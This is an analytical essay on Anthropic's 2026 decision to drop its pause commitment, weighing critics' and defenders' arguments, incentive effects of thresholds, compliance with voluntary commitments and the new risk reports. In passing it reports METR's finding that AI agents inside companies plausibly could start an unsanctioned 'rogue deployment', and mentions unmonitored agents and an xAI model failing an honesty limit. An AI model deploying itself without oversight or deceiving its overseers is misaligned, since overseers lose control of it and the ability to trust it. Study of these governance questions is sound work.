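Anthropic explained at length why it dropped its promise to pause, but people who agree on the facts still disagree about what the change means. Critics think the company removed a protection, while defenders think it stopped making a promise it would not have kept. Others had expected the promise to fail as soon as keeping it became expensive, however it was worded.

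### What the critics think was lost

The Center for AI Safety said the change removed a commitment never to release catastrophically harmful AI. It argued that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind now all lack a robust commitment not to release models they themselves judge highly dangerous. That claim depends on what "robust" means, because OpenAI's framework still forbids releasing such a model without safeguards that OpenAI judges sufficient. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz similarly complains that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety but also decides which arguments are good.

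A promise to pause can do some good even if the company would probably break it. GovAI pointed out that releasing a model without the promised safeguards would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps regulators' attention. Pausing would have shown that Anthropic took its own warnings seriously. Under the new policy, the company could publicly report that the risk is unacceptably high, justify releasing the model anyway, and expect a milder reaction.

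The Center for AI Safety also fears that looser commitments will speed up AI development, and that faster development will give every company a reason to loosen its commitments further. Gallagher, of The Midas Project, wants outside standards for every developer because of this competition. She argues that the only problem with Anthropic's old requirements was that they applied to Anthropic alone.

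None of this shows that Anthropic's models became more dangerous in February 2026. GovAI found that the company had kept its existing safeguards and weakened only its promises about later models. The Next Web reports that Anthropic did loosen the biology safeguards on one public model during the year. The change may have made dangerous work easier, or may only have spared legitimate biologists some refusals.

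### How a strict threshold can bias the evidence

Karnofsky, who also led the work on version 3.0, thinks the old promise was doing harm. His argument has five steps:

1. A company promises to stop if a model reaches a certain level of ability before certain safeguards are ready.
2. It chooses the safeguards by asking what would make the risk low, and some turn out to be out of reach. Anthropic would have had to protect its models from state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no way to do that within about two years without pausing, possibly for years.
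3. The tests do not settle whether a model has reached the level, so somebody has to make a judgement.
4. Announcing that the model has reached it would badly damage the company. Karnofsky thinks it would do the public little good, because competitors would carry on and few outsiders would find the evidence convincing.
5. The people making the judgement therefore feel pressure to conclude that the model is still below the level, or that the safeguards are nearly ready.

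Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company considers only its own losses and would lose 100 units by failing to announce a dangerous model. If it would lose 10 units by making an announcement, it does better to make one whenever it thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that the model is dangerous. If it would lose 80 units, the chance has to exceed 80 per cent. A company that puts the chance at 50 per cent would make an announcement in the first case but not in the second, on the same evidence.

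The main evidence for the argument is Karnofsky's own account of working at Anthropic, and he was defending a change he had wanted for a year. But GovAI accepted that the incentive was real. Anthropic's last major decision under the old policy, on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research, also rested on judgements that the company itself found too subjective.

The pressure seems to depend on whether a company can meet the requirement. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards, which it was able to implement, without proof that its model needed them. OpenAI also promptly announced that Astra might have reached the top danger level in OpenAI's framework, even though the framework required it to halt development in that case. OpenAI could decide for itself which safeguards would end the halt, so the announcement probably had milder consequences for it than a similar one would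 have had for Anthropic under the old policy.

If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic should have found it easier to admit that a model had crossed a threshold once the automatic pause was gone. The evidence since February is mixed. In November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for automated research, but it was telling investors, and it could not safely withhold such a finding from them. It had already rewritten the thresholds for both automated research and new weapons.

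According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote in August that its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new weapons threshold, which a model meets only if it can replace scarce experts. The models may not have met the old threshold either, since it concerned far more destructive weapons. Still, Anthropic was adjusting its thresholds as its models improved, and it had removed the harshest consequence of reaching them months earlier.

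The argument applies to any threshold with a severe consequence if the evidence is unclear and the company judges its own models. A law with the same design would create the same pressure. One remedy is to soften the consequence, as Anthropic did. Another is to let someone the consequence would not affect decide whether the model has reached the threshold. Karnofsky's reasoning supports this second remedy at least as well as the first.

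### Keeping a promise, escaping it or dropping it

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's commentary, at first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and then either paused, falling behind its competitors, or used the escape clause when the time came. They thought the third option was best, which was to drop the promise openly, explain why, and add other measures.

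The escape clause became easier to use. In version 1.0, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. From version 2.0, it might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund worried that this would tempt Anthropic to argue that its model added little risk, even when it added a lot.

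Their support came with reservations. They thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that the new reports still left the company "grading its own homework". They also thought Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on its competitors, such as keeping a minimum number of staff on its safety goals or requiring board approval before it releases models above a certain level of ability. These promises would not have replaced the pause, but they show that Anthropic had more choice than the three options suggest.

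Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that its promise was binding. Dropping the promise corrected that impression, and in that sense the weaker text is more honest. But the correction also led some people to trust Anthropic's remaining commitments less.

In his review of the August risk report, Mowshowitz argues that companies could not risk writing strict rules if they could never relax them. But he wants them to need much better reasons for relaxing a rule than they do now, especially when a model is about to reach the threshold, and to accept some real drawbacks of keeping a rule even when it has come to look foolish. He expects that leading developers would change a threshold if a model crossed it in a way that seemed harmless, and that they would act if a model was obviously dangerous but had not technically crossed one.

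### Could a voluntary promise ever have held?

Anthropic dropped its promise nineteen months after Hermle and Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. As Gallagher summarizes it, their reasoning applies even to a company that starts out caring about safety, because it still depends on outside money and computing power.

Karnofsky agrees with much of this. He does not believe any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy, and he says a large voluntary pause was never a main goal. He had hoped the policies would push staff to build safeguards and give lawmakers tested practices to copy. On that view, a company loses little by admitting it would not pause alone, and lawmakers learn they cannot leave the matter to companies.

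Both Anthropic and OpenAI accepted costly delays in late 2026, which complicates the prediction because it suggests that companies do not always give in to commercial pressure. But no promise required Anthropic to delay its training run, so the case does not show that a written promise can bind a company. A delay of at least six weeks is also a much smaller sacrifice than the pause, possibly lasting years, that Karnofsky thought the old policy could require.

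### Two explanations from the study of organisations

Zhu's two explanations for gaps in changelogs come from wider research on how behaviour differs from rules. One is Vaughan's "structural secrecy", in which nobody sees everything the specialists are doing. The other is Meyer and Rowan's "decoupling", in which the rules on display are separated from the actual work. Nils Brunsson, a Swedish organisation theorist, called a similar pattern "organised hypocrisy".

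| | Structural secrecy | Decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| Why published rules and conduct differ | Nobody puts the pieces together | The rules serve to satisfy outsiders |
| What a changelog would leave out | Changes its writers did not notice, good or bad | Mostly changes that look bad |
| What would help | Someone with a view of the whole | Outside checks on conduct |

Decoupling better fits how developers disclosed weakened promises, but Zhu also found some support for structural secrecy. Developers often named a general theme and left out the individual promises that had changed under it.

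The same ideas can be tested on what companies do. Anthropic's filters for biological weapons did not cover its contractors' traffic for eleven months. This looks like structural secrecy, since the company could have had a sound policy and good filters while nobody checked that the filters covered every route. xAI released a coding model that failed the company's own honesty limit. This looks more like decoupling, because xAI knew the model's score and argued that the rule did not apply.

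### Sixteen companies with the same promises

If wording determined conduct, companies that made the same promises should behave alike. The 2023 White House commitments allow a rough test of this, because sixteen companies eventually accepted them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording, such as whether a company offered bounties or prizes for finding flaws and whether it limited access to its model weights.

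Two of the researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, for a total of 480 scores. They used only material the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6 per cent of the scores and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon and Meta | 67% each |
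| Average of all sixteen | 53% |
| Apple | 13% |

The wording was nearly identical for every company, so it cannot explain the gap of 70 percentage points between OpenAI and Apple. Some of the gap comes from circumstances. Apple signed only in July 2024, and several other signatories mostly do not develop their own models. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for leading developers, averaged 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies.

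Specific wording did not guarantee action either. The commitment to reward outsiders for reporting flaws is one of the more concrete ones, yet half the companies scored zero on it. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which is also a way of advertising them. The lowest average, 17 per cent, was for protecting model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. (The results section gives 22.9 per cent, but that is impossible if, as it also states, no company got full marks. The other five companies could then have earned at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 20.8 per cent.)

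A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. The companies had not promised to publish anything except under the commitment on public reporting. The study also can't show what they would have done without the commitments. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report after six months what they did to keep each promise, which would at least make it easier to see what had changed.

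There is even less evidence about safety frameworks. According to Gallagher's summary, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that twelve companies had published or updated frameworks in 2025, but that their effectiveness remained uncertain and outside assessments of compliance were limited.

### Does a promise change what staff do?

The best evidence that wording affects conduct comes from Karnofsky, although he supported weakening the wording. He believes Anthropic made its models harder to jailbreak for biological and chemical weapons than it would have without the policy. Researchers had to build filters, and other teams had to install them, keep them fast and deal with customers the filters wrongly blocked. These teams had different managers and priorities, but staff could use the goal to settle disagreements because the company had declared it publicly. When someone proposed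 loosening a filter, colleagues would point out that the company would have to explain the change in its next public update.

Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. The security standard had a more mixed effect, partly because staff disagreed about whether it required stopping even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model. Anthropic put much of its effort into limiting how quickly data could leave its systems, and Karnofsky worries that it neglected more ordinary security work as a result.

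This account gives the critics a stronger case than the text alone does. If a public promise helps safety staff win arguments inside a company, weakening it could make them lose some later, even if no safeguard changes on the day of the edit. Karnofsky answers that realistic goals will motivate people more than impossible ones. He thinks embarrassment, annoyed leaders and poor performance reviews will still give staff a strong reason to meet the new goals. But a company that chooses goals it can achieve may choose easy ones, and meeting them does not show that the remaining risk is low.

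In 2026, some developers did more than their frameworks required. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the assessment described in its *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. In its framework at the time, OpenAI promised to use outside evaluators only when they were "available and feasible".

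Decoupling normally means an organisation claims to do more than it does, but here companies did more than they had promised. They may prefer to promise less than they do now that critics and regulators can hold broken promises against them. But the public record probably makes loose wording look better than it is, because companies announce the good things they do voluntarily, while a company with a vague policy can act badly without visibly breaking it.

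### Did Anthropic deliver the new reports?

Anthropic's defenders rely partly on the reports that it promised in place of the pause. So far, it has published them on time.

| Document | Due | Published |
|---|---|---|
| First risk report | Came with version 3.0 | 24 February 2026 |
| METR's review of its section on automated research | No deadline | 8 May 2026 |
| Second risk report | By 24 August 2026 | 14 August 2026 |
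| Third risk report | By 14 February 2027 | Not yet due |

The second report contained information that would not have appeared in an ordinary system card. In it, Anthropic revealed an internal model, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than its best public one. On a test of how well a model could replace the company's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent and Claude Mythos 5 50.3 per cent. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company did not plan to release the model but was not slowing development broadly either. Mowshowitz lists other awkward disclosures, including unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and a training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour.

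GovAI noted that the reports contain broadly the same information that companies are expected to give regulators under SB 53 and the EU Code. Anthropic's main addition is therefore to publish this information, which is still valuable because it lets outsiders read and criticise the argument.

Outside review has been useful but has little force. METR found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the first report did not adequately support its conclusion. Under Anthropic's July 2026 policy, a formal reviewer has to assess the company's reasoning and redactions and may publish any disagreements. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy still make the decisions, and the policy does not require them to change one if the reviewer finds the argument inadequate.

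Anthropic also did not have to obtain a full outside review of either report. In April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request one, but it had not used that power when the August report came out. METR later reviewed two sections of that report. The next report should be a stricter test, because Anthropic has since declared that the automated research threshold has been met, and its plan for that threshold includes outside review. The company also promises a roughly annual outside check on whether it followed its procedures. That check could confirm that the reports appeared on time, but it would not assess whether the models were safe.

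### Did other companies follow?

GovAI feared that others would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. Zhu's counts do not show a general rush to do so. In the earlier revisions by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, 66 of 88 changes to existing commitments, or 75 per cent, were weakenings. In the revisions that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI made after February 2026, the share was 41 of 74, or 55 per cent. Without xAI, it was 17 of 40. (These figures leave out Naver's revision and Microsoft's, which came in the same month as Anthropic's.)

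The counts could miss Anthropic's influence on the most important promises. Six weeks after Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, Meta changed its default response to a critical-risk model from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". The two edits are similar, but Meta could have reached the same view of competition independently. xAI weakened the most commitments after February, but it published no reasons that could show whether Anthropic's decision played a part.

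Karnofsky had hoped that competitors would copy the new reports and try to match their quality. Meta's preparedness reports come closest, but unlike Anthropic's, they appear only when there is a release to explain.
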